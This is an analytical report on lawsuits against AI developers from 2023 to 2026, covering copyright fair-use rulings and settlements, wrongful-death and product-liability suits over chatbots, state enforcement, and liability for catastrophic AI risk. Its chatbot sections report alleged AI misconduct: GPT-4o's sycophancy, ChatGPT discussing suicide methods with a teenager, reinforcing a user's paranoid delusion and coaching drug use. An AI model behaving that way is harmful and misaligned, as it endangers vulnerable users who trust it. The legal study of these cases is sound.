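In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on fair use within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, which he held was also fair use. But it had earlier downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library, which he held was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with the books.

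Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but with very different reasoning. He thought market dilution would often make it illegal to train on books without permission. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor, blames "poor lawyering" for the result. Since the case was not a class action, the ruling bound only those authors, and a trial was still due on other issues.

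The judges disagreed mainly over competition from AI-written books. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce large amounts of text very quickly. His economic argument is stronger, but whether copyright protects authors from this kind of competition is a legal question that no appeals court had settled for generative AI. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) advises later plaintiffs to collect the market evidence that the Kadrey authors lacked, which a repeat litigant can do in its next case.

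### The ruling against ROSS

The first appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training came in September 2026 and concerned a much simpler system. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the search engine, each pairing a legal question with passages from court decisions. The contractor took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each decision.

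Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the Third Circuit that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use, because its purpose was very similar and ROSS hoped to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. The trial judge had found that ROSS infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), he had also accepted the lost-licence argument, ruling that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough.

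Writing for a copyright owners' trade group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should worry AI developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court gave too much protection to plain statements of law. The ruling will probably help plaintiffs most when an AI product directly replaces theirs. ROSS's system only returned passages from existing decisions, and the court stressed that it was not generative AI.

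The ruling could not change ROSS's conduct. The company had closed in 2021, saying that the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise money.

### How a class action created leverage

Alsup's decision was mostly a victory for Anthropic, since it could keep training on books it bought. The piracy claim was still going to trial, but only three authors had sued. Even if they had owned ten of the pirated books between them and won the maximum of $150,000 for each, Anthropic would have owed only $1.5 million.

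In July 2025 Alsup certified a class of everyone who owned rights in the pirated books. Copyright law, like the Illinois face-scan law, sets the damages, usually $750 to $30,000 a work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list contained 482,460 works.

| Award per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (usual minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
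| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

The maximum award was more than Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025. No court was likely to award that much, but Anthropic could save money by settling even if it expected a far smaller award. If it thought it had an 80% chance of losing, $1.5 billion was cheaper than a trial as long as it expected a loss to cost more than about $3,900 a work, less than 3% of the maximum.

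The authors had a strong reason to settle too. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class certification, and the two sides had finished their written arguments when they reached a deal in August 2025. If Anthropic had won, the case would have shrunk to the three authors' own claims. Because of that risk, the authors settled for about 2% of the theoretical maximum damages.

### What Anthropic had to change

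The settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies of the books but did not require any changes to its models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic stated that the two pirated collections in the case were not in the training data for any model it released commercially.

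Some authors wanted more than the settlement gave them and asked the court to order Anthropic to delete models, credit its sources, set up a licensing scheme or stop training on scanned books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, replied that these demands went beyond the settlement and what the case could achieve. Authors can still sue over anything Claude generates. Alsup's fair use ruling also stands, though it does not bind other judges.

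The settlement did make piracy far more expensive than buying books. If buying and scanning a book costs $30, Anthropic could have acquired every book on the list for about $14.5 million, or 1% of what it paid to settle. Most of the seven million files brought no payment, because many were duplicates, foreign books or works whose owners had not registered the copyright in time. But even spread over all seven million, the settlement comes to about $214 a file. A developer that expects a similar class action has a good reason to buy its books, but no reason to ask authors for permission. In Cooter's terms, piracy now carries a sanction, while training on a book has a price, the cost of one copy.

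Copyright owners filed claims for 91.3% of the works, an unusually high rate for a class action. Publishers usually take half of each payment, so an author with one book gets about $1,500. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles, stands to receive about $21 million. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million but received $101.6 million because, Writer Beware explains, the judge based the fee on their hours instead of a share of the fund. Two of the later appeals came from other law firms that want part of the fees. In a third, an author objects to the exclusion of unregistered books.

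Anthropic could afford to pay. In September 2025, the same week that the parties filed the settlement, it announced raising $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was less than 1% of that valuation but about 30% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was then just over $5 billion. By February 2026, its valuation had reached $380 billion and its annualized revenue $14 billion, so the settlement equalled about 11% of a year's revenue. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

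### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The largest pending case is a multidistrict litigation in Manhattan before Judge Sidney Stein. It combines the suits by the Authors Guild and the *Times* with about ten others. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. On November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and he had not ruled by mid-November.

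Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, says the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for separate fixed damages, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. Many may not qualify, because the owner must have registered the work in time and a court can treat a whole newspaper issue as one work. Still, a ruling against fair use would expose OpenAI to a bill several times larger than Anthropic's, and unlike Anthropic's, it would be for the training itself.

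OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles and almost never repeat them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200. The figure comes from OpenAI's side and depends on how much text counts as a copy, but it suggests that the publishers will have to rely mainly on arguments about competition and lost licence fees. Several outside briefs attack the market dilution theory, and the US government is among the outside parties that support fair use.

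### Song lyrics

Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude could reproduce their lyrics. In January 2025 they got Anthropic to agree to keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. Two months later, Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics for training while the case continued (Sookman, 2025).

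The publishers have since asked Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs. Anthropic replies that training is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Lee seemed sympathetic to the fair use defence on October 21, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She did not rule at either hearing.

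The publishers also tried to build on the authors' success. After the Bartz case exposed Anthropic's piracy, they asked to add piracy claims to their own suit. Lee refused, so in January 2026 they filed a second suit over more than 20,000 songs and demanded $3 billion, which is the $150,000 maximum for each of 20,000 songs. In November a judge dismissed their claims but allowed them to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Evidence from one case can help later plaintiffs, but it doesn't guarantee them the same leverage.

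### A German court finds copies inside the model

Song lyrics also led to one of the most important European judgments. GEMA, a German society that collects fees for songwriters, sued OpenAI because simple prompts could get ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. European law permits some copying to analyse text and data, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorised works. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting the argument that users cause them.

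A week earlier, an English judge had ruled against Getty on a similar question, finding that Stability AI's image model was not an illegal copy because it did not store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore avoid some national copyright laws by training elsewhere, though the Munich ruling would still apply to any model that has memorised protected lyrics and operates in Germany.

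The German judgment was not final. GEMA wanted OpenAI to pay for a licence, and in 2024 it had proposed that developers of generative AI pay 30% of their net income from these products. The ruling covered nine songs, so OpenAI could comply by blocking or removing their lyrics, without changing how it trains on anything else.

### From pirated libraries to licences

Anthropic began replacing its pirated books before the authors sued. In February 2024, six months before the Bartz suit, it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to acquire books. Alsup's ruling quotes an internal message showing that the company had become less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons". Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta in summer 2023. The threat of a lawsuit therefore probably helped change how Anthropic acquired data, but the company kept the pirated library until the settlement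 required it to destroy the books.

Meta, by contrast, considered spending up to $100 million on book licences, then used pirated collections instead. In 2024, while the Kadrey case was under way, it downloaded many more pirated books. One employee had warned that licensing even a single book would weaken the company's fair use defence. If a licence counts as evidence of a licensing market, the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage a developer from paying for one.

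Other developers have signed licences. OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Condé Nast and News Corp. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) describes licensing as the safer path. The lawsuits can't explain all of these deals, because the Associated Press signed in July 2023, five months before the *Times* sued. The deals also give OpenAI things that fair use would not, such as current articles in a convenient form and permission to display them in ChatGPT.

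Licences to train AI on books are beginning to have a market price. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors an optional deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000 a book for three years of use in training, split equally between author and publisher. The $5,000 is more than the Bartz settlement paid for each pirated book.

### Record labels changed the products

The major record labels sued two song generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Their settlements changed the products much more than the authors' settlement changed Claude. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two agreed to launch a new service trained on licensed music. Udio immediately stopped users from downloading their songs, which angered many users. Warner settled with both companies the next month. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones and to let only paying users download songs, up to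 a limit. Musicians can choose whether to let the services use their names and voices.

The labels got these terms because they were negotiating for themselves. A label owns a large catalogue, knows it will deal with the same companies for years and can put product limits in a licence. The lawyers in Bartz represented hundreds of thousands of owners, many of whom would never agree on future licence terms. Suno and Udio were also small companies that depended on music, so they had less power to refuse than Anthropic or OpenAI would have.

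These are real changes in conduct if the companies keep their promises. They mainly protect the labels' income, because a song that users can't download is harder to upload to Spotify, where it would compete with the labels' artists. Not all other labels and services had accepted the same terms, and McKool Smith reported that Universal's suit against Suno was continuing after Warner's settlement.

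### Who gains when developers need licences

Licences can protect the largest developers because a small company may have to pay as much as a large one for the same data. If a developer pays L a year for licences and earns revenue R, licences take up

share of revenue = L / R

If a broad collection of licences cost $500 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 2.5% of its revenue on them. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would need ten times its revenue. At HarperCollins's price, licensing the 482,460 books in the Bartz settlement for three years would cost about $2.4 billion.

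A royalty set as a percentage of revenue, as GEMA proposed, would reduce this advantage, since the start-up would owe little until it had customers. Developers could pass much of the royalty on to customers, as tobacco companies did with their settlement's charge per pack. But negotiating thousands of separate licences would still favour companies with large legal departments, and large publishers would be easier to deal with than individual authors.

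Groups concerned about competition disagree on the remedy. Hendrix lists the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, among the plaintiffs' supporters, while Engine, which represents start-ups, supports OpenAI and Microsoft. Even if training data were free, the biggest developers would still have an advantage because they have the most computing power. The rule in Bartz is easier on small companies than compulsory licensing would be, because they can buy used books. Some researchers have trained smaller models entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text.

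### Did the plaintiffs get the change they wanted?

For many copyright owners, a licence achieves what they sued for. They objected to companies using their work without permission or payment, not to machines reading it. If a developer that used to take books now asks first, and the owner can refuse, it has changed how it makes decisions, even if the resulting model is identical. The record labels' deals also limit what users can do with the product.

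The Bartz settlement, however, suggests that lawsuits have a limited effect on how developers behave. Anthropic paid for the way it had obtained books, but it kept its models and could still train on other books without their authors' consent. An author who didn't want Claude to learn from her book received about $1,500 but couldn't prevent it. OpenAI and Microsoft were still defending the same right to train when they asked Stein for a ruling.

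The evidence so far suggests that the lawsuits have changed how some developers obtain data more than whether they train on it. Copyright suits so far mostly fit the licensing-cost pattern, with music generators as the main exception. The suits also give developers little reason to make a model safer, since a dangerous model trained entirely on licensed books would satisfy the plaintiffs.

Even the licences may not last, since HarperCollins's deal runs for three years and News Corp's with OpenAI for five. If the courts decide that training is fair use, publishers will have to persuade developers to renew by offering new articles or better access, because they will no longer be able to threaten to sue over training.

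## 2024 to 2026: lawsuits over harm from chatbots

People who sue over injuries from chatbots argue that the model itself is dangerous, which the copyright owners had no reason to claim. In October 2024 Megan Garcia brought the first American wrongful death suit of this kind, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. Garcia accused the company of negligence, defective design and deceiving its customers. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had supplied technology for the app.

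### The Garcia ruling

Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars suits over harmful speech, even speech that allegedly leads to suicide. On May 21, 2025, she let most of the claims proceed, as Campbell (2025) reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

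Google also remained a defendant. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) explains that Conway thought Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. After similar suits over jaw implants, several suppliers of raw materials stopped selling to implant makers. A developer that sells access to its model might likewise refuse to supply companion apps for children, though many of the plaintiffs would welcome that.

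In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. That ended the case ten months before its trial date. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges, and no jury decided whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death.

### The lawyers who moved on to OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Edelson PC, one of the firms behind the Facebook face recognition settlement, filed the suit with the Tech Justice Law Project, a campaign group that had also represented Garcia.

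On November 6 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits, for six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The lawyers allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter users and agree with them.

The Social Media Victims Law Center began in 2021 with suits against social media companies. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, had represented asbestos victims. The Lanier Law Firm, whose founder later won the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, joined one of the seven cases. These lawyers reused the main argument of the social media cases, that a company had designed its product to create dependence. They objected to ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its imitation of human empathy and its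 habit of prolonging conversations. They had hired experts on AI, whose work they could use in every case.

They then asked for a single judge to handle pretrial work, estimating that eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI staff and 15 experts. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put twelve cases into a coordinated proceeding (JCCP) called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

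OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and another Edelson client opposed it. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had filed the first case with Edelson, no longer represented the Raines by then, and the two organisations disagreed about how to run the case. Edelson had good reason to object because it had the oldest case. The order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, and the firm might have to share the leadership and the fees in a coordinated proceeding.

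Edelson's other client was a bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. In December Edelson sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court, as Fortune (2025) reported. About three weeks later Hagens Berman, which had represented states against the tobacco companies, sued OpenAI in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

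OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second suit or pause it until the first was over. He refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg reasoned that the chatbot's roles in Adams's death and in Soelberg's suicide were different questions. One firm represents the killer's estate and the other represents his victim's, so their clients have different interests.

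The claims have also spread beyond suicide and delusions. In May 2026 the parents of a 19-year-old student sued over his fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI by October and then filed four more. In two of them it worked with McKool Smith, one of the firms that represented Texas against Meta.

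Most rulings so far have been about procedure. Murphy's order stopped OpenAI from challenging the complaints until the new judge arrived. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families in San Francisco still did not know whether the law can hold the company responsible. *Garcia* is still the best-known ruling on the legal questions these cases share.

### Is a chatbot a product?

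Strict liability covers products but generally not services, so if ChatGPT is a service, the families will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases. OpenAI made a similar argument in Florida, where it faces three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The families reply, as Garcia did, that they are suing over design features the company chose.

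Plaintiffs also have to identify a defect. In the Pinto case, they could point to a $2.35 shield that Ford had left out. Developers may answer that nobody can trace a chatbot's reply to a particular piece of programming, so there is no equivalent part to replace. That objection is serious when the claim is about one bad sentence, but much weaker when it is about missing age checks or letting a dangerous conversation continue. The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology to stop conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but not to stop conversations about self-harm.

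OpenAI's later models may help the families prove that a safer design was possible. In October 2025 the company announced that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. California courts allow plaintiffs to use later design changes as evidence in strict liability cases, though the families would still have to show that OpenAI could have made the improvement earlier.

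### Is its output protected speech?

Courts have usually protected artists and publishers from suits like these. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs. Character Technologies argued that its users had the same right to receive a chatbot's words as to hear a song.

Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was not convinced that the output was speech. The companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", she wrote, in a passage quoted by Futurism (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind these chatbots). She only declined to decide at such an early stage that the output was protected, so Tech Justice Law overstated the ruling when it summarised it as a finding that chatbot output is not protected speech.

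An appeals court may not share her doubts. People use chatbots to learn about politics and medicine, and a government that could punish any answer it disliked would limit what they can read. The families have a better argument, which is that ChatGPT's replies differ from Osbourne's song because he sang the same words to everyone, while ChatGPT was replying to a particular teenager who had described his suicidal thoughts. A court could accept that the replies are speech and still hold the company responsible for them, as it could with a human adviser.

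### Does Section 230 apply?

People suing social media companies had to avoid basing their claims on other users' posts, but a chatbot's developer can't as easily attribute the chatbot's words to someone else. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not cover AI-generated text.

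Developers could argue that a model only rearranges its training data in response to a user's prompt. This defence might work when a chatbot quotes a website, as a search engine does. It is much less convincing for a long personal conversation in which no third party wrote the chatbot's replies. According to the National Law Review, the defence is very unlikely to succeed.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

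Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which can prevent someone else's carelessness from counting as a legal cause of the death. OpenAI also disputes the facts of Adam's case. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

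Adam's parents say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as many mentions as OpenAI's monitoring system flagged in his own messages. Both sides' figures could be accurate, since a message urging someone to call a helpline may also mention suicide. The stronger allegation is that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with Adam and helped him plan his death.

The large number of users makes causation harder to prove. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, so a death after such a conversation doesn't show that the conversation caused it. Asbestos plaintiffs with mesothelioma could prove causation more easily, because the disease rarely has any cause other than asbestos.

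Lawyers who bring many cases can look for one that avoids this problem. In October 2026 two of the groups sued over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a jury accepts both claims, OpenAI can't use the defence it raised against the Raines.

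### Does a developer have to warn anyone?

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

The families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, want OpenAI to have a similar duty. In June 2025 the company banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, but she opened another, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. The province is also suing, and alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

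In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of these suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information.

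This argument resembles the gun makers' defence that they had never dealt with the people who committed the crimes. It is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI's staff had allegedly read one user's messages and thought she was dangerous. A broad duty to warn could lead developers to report many harmless people and to watch private conversations more closely. A duty that applied only once staff had identified a danger would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also favour a company that never checked users' messages.

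### An order within days

Most of these cases will take years, but a court can act much faster when a plaintiff is in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. She also alleged that the company's automated system had closed his account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee had reopened it the next day.

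OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first heard about her situation. She sued on April 9. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also gave the company four days to hand over the man's chat logs.

Kahn issued the order quickly because it was narrow. OpenAI had already blocked the account, so complying took almost no effort, and Kahn did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The order protected one woman from one account but did not change how OpenAI reviews other accounts, and the Tumbler Ridge case shows that a banned user can open a new one. A judge would need much more evidence before ordering OpenAI to change its whole system.

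### What the states want

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims of negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, a claim that had divided courts in the opioid cases. Florida sought civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The case briefly went to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

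On September 28, Florida went much further and requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The ban on offering ChatGPT to minors resembles the limits on teenagers in Meta's settlement but is stricter. The guardrail requirement would let one state judge control how OpenAI develops models for the whole world. Courts rarely grant such broad orders before a trial, but the request gives Florida something to bargain with.

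Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14. The states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. This approach borrows from the cases against Meta and avoids some of the disputes in the private suits, because a state that proves deception doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death.

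Besides harm to children, the eight complaints criticise OpenAI for rushing from one model to the next without enough testing and for breaking a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also warn that AI agents could commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. State consumer protection laws generally allow injunctions as well as penalties, so a settlement could include terms on model testing, which private plaintiffs have little reason to demand.

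Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas had earlier obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over face recognition but few restrictions, so the state's involvement doesn't guarantee strong terms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has not sued, but *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies. The subpoenas reportedly demand documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. If the FTC finds deception, it can negotiate an order that applies nationally, and such orders often last 20 years.

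### Which changes can the lawsuits claim?

Character Technologies and OpenAI have already changed their products, but other pressures grew over the same months. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a warning letter from state attorneys general, an FTC inquiry and a new California law on chatbots, all from 2025.

| Date | Change | What came first | Likely influence of the suits |
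|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s and plans parental controls | Garcia's suit in October; a suit by Texas families days earlier | Large |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Attorneys general's letter and the Raine suit in August; FTC inquiry in September | Large |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Several more suits; FTC inquiry; California law and a proposed federal ban in October | Moderate |
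| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to apply teenage settings | Raine suit; FTC inquiry; Senate hearing in September 2025 | Moderate |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | An earlier attempt to remove it in August 2025; eight suits over the model | Small to moderate |
| February 2026 | OpenAI promises to refer more dangerous users to police | Press reports on Tumbler Ridge; demands from Canadian ministers | Small |

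OpenAI's parental controls are the change that the lawsuits most plausibly caused. The company promised them in a blog post on the day the Raines sued and launched them about a month later. OpenAI may have been planning them already, but the timing suggests that the suit at least made it move faster. But a parent has to set the controls up, so they may reach few of the teenagers who most need them. Age estimation works without a parent, so it could protect more teenagers if it recognises them as teenagers.

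Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the most important change in the table, because it takes the product away from the group the suits were about. The ban is hard to attribute to any one cause. The company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports, and two senators had proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. But Garcia and other parents helped create that political pressure by making their cases public, so the suits probably deserve part of the credit even if no lawyer demanded a ban.

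The ban's effect depends partly on what rivals do, as with Meta's time limits. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters in January 2026, shortly before its trial in New Mexico, but the makers of smaller apps attract less attention from lawyers and may have too little money to be worth suing.

The lawsuits had less to do with GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, because it had a newer one. It restored GPT-4o for paying users after they complained. When it withdrew the model again, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI therefore lost little by giving it up, as with Snapchat's speed filter. The suits may still have made OpenAI less willing to restore it a second time.

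OpenAI's promise to tell the police about more users came about two months before the first Tumbler Ridge suits in the United States, so the shooting and the reaction in Canada explain it better than the suits do. OpenAI must have expected lawsuits, but it would have faced strong pressure to change its policy even without them.

### When safety records become evidence

Plaintiffs in these cases rely heavily on OpenAI's own records and public statements. The Raines cite the messages that its monitoring system flagged, and British Columbia cites the staff recommendation to call the police. The eight states quote OpenAI's public admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A company that didn't monitor its users or publish its failures would have given plaintiffs less evidence.

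There is no public evidence that AI developers have started keeping fewer records, as General Motors apparently did with its list of forbidden words. Developers also have an incentive to keep records, and National Law Review advises them to document their safety testing because it will put them in a better position in court. That advice suits a company whose tests went well or that fixed the problems it found. But if managers chose to ignore a serious danger, the company is still safer with no written record of it.

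OpenAI asked the court to seal some of the evidence, namely the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported. *Mother Jones*, which had printed Ford's memo in 1977, had already published parts of the conversations. On December 8, Corley ordered the release of most of the logs but, at the plaintiffs' request, held back passages with practical advice on making weapons.

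## 2023 to 2026: liability for catastrophic AI harm

Each of the chatbot suits concerns one death or a few, and a large developer can afford to lose many of them. Some developers' leaders warn of far larger harms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). After a disaster on that scale, there might be nobody left to sue the company responsible, and it could not pay the damages.

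### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to $1 billion to remove the risk. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion. It expects to lose a ten-thousandth of that, or $10 million, and on financial grounds alone it will spend no more than $10 million on prevention. In general

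expected bill = p × (the smaller of L and A)

where p is the chance of the disaster, L is the loss and A is what the company is worth.

| Size of the disaster | Expected loss to everyone | Expected bill for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

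The developer pays no more once the loss exceeds $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to take a precaution that would reduce a $10 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one. Purdue was judgment-proof partly because its owners had taken so much money out, but an AI developer could be judgment-proof even if its owners had taken out nothing.

Multiplying the damages by 1/q doesn't help, because the company couldn't pay the original award, let alone a larger one. Ordinary insurance doesn't help either, since policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

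The $10 million figure measures only the incentive that liability adds. Developers may still spend far more, since their staff would suffer in the disaster too.

### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens, through smaller cases they can afford. When a system hurts people and could easily have done much worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the danger in the example also led to ten smaller cases of equal size, each would add $100 million in punitive damages to ordinary compensation. The developer would then be liable for the whole $1 billion and stay solvent.

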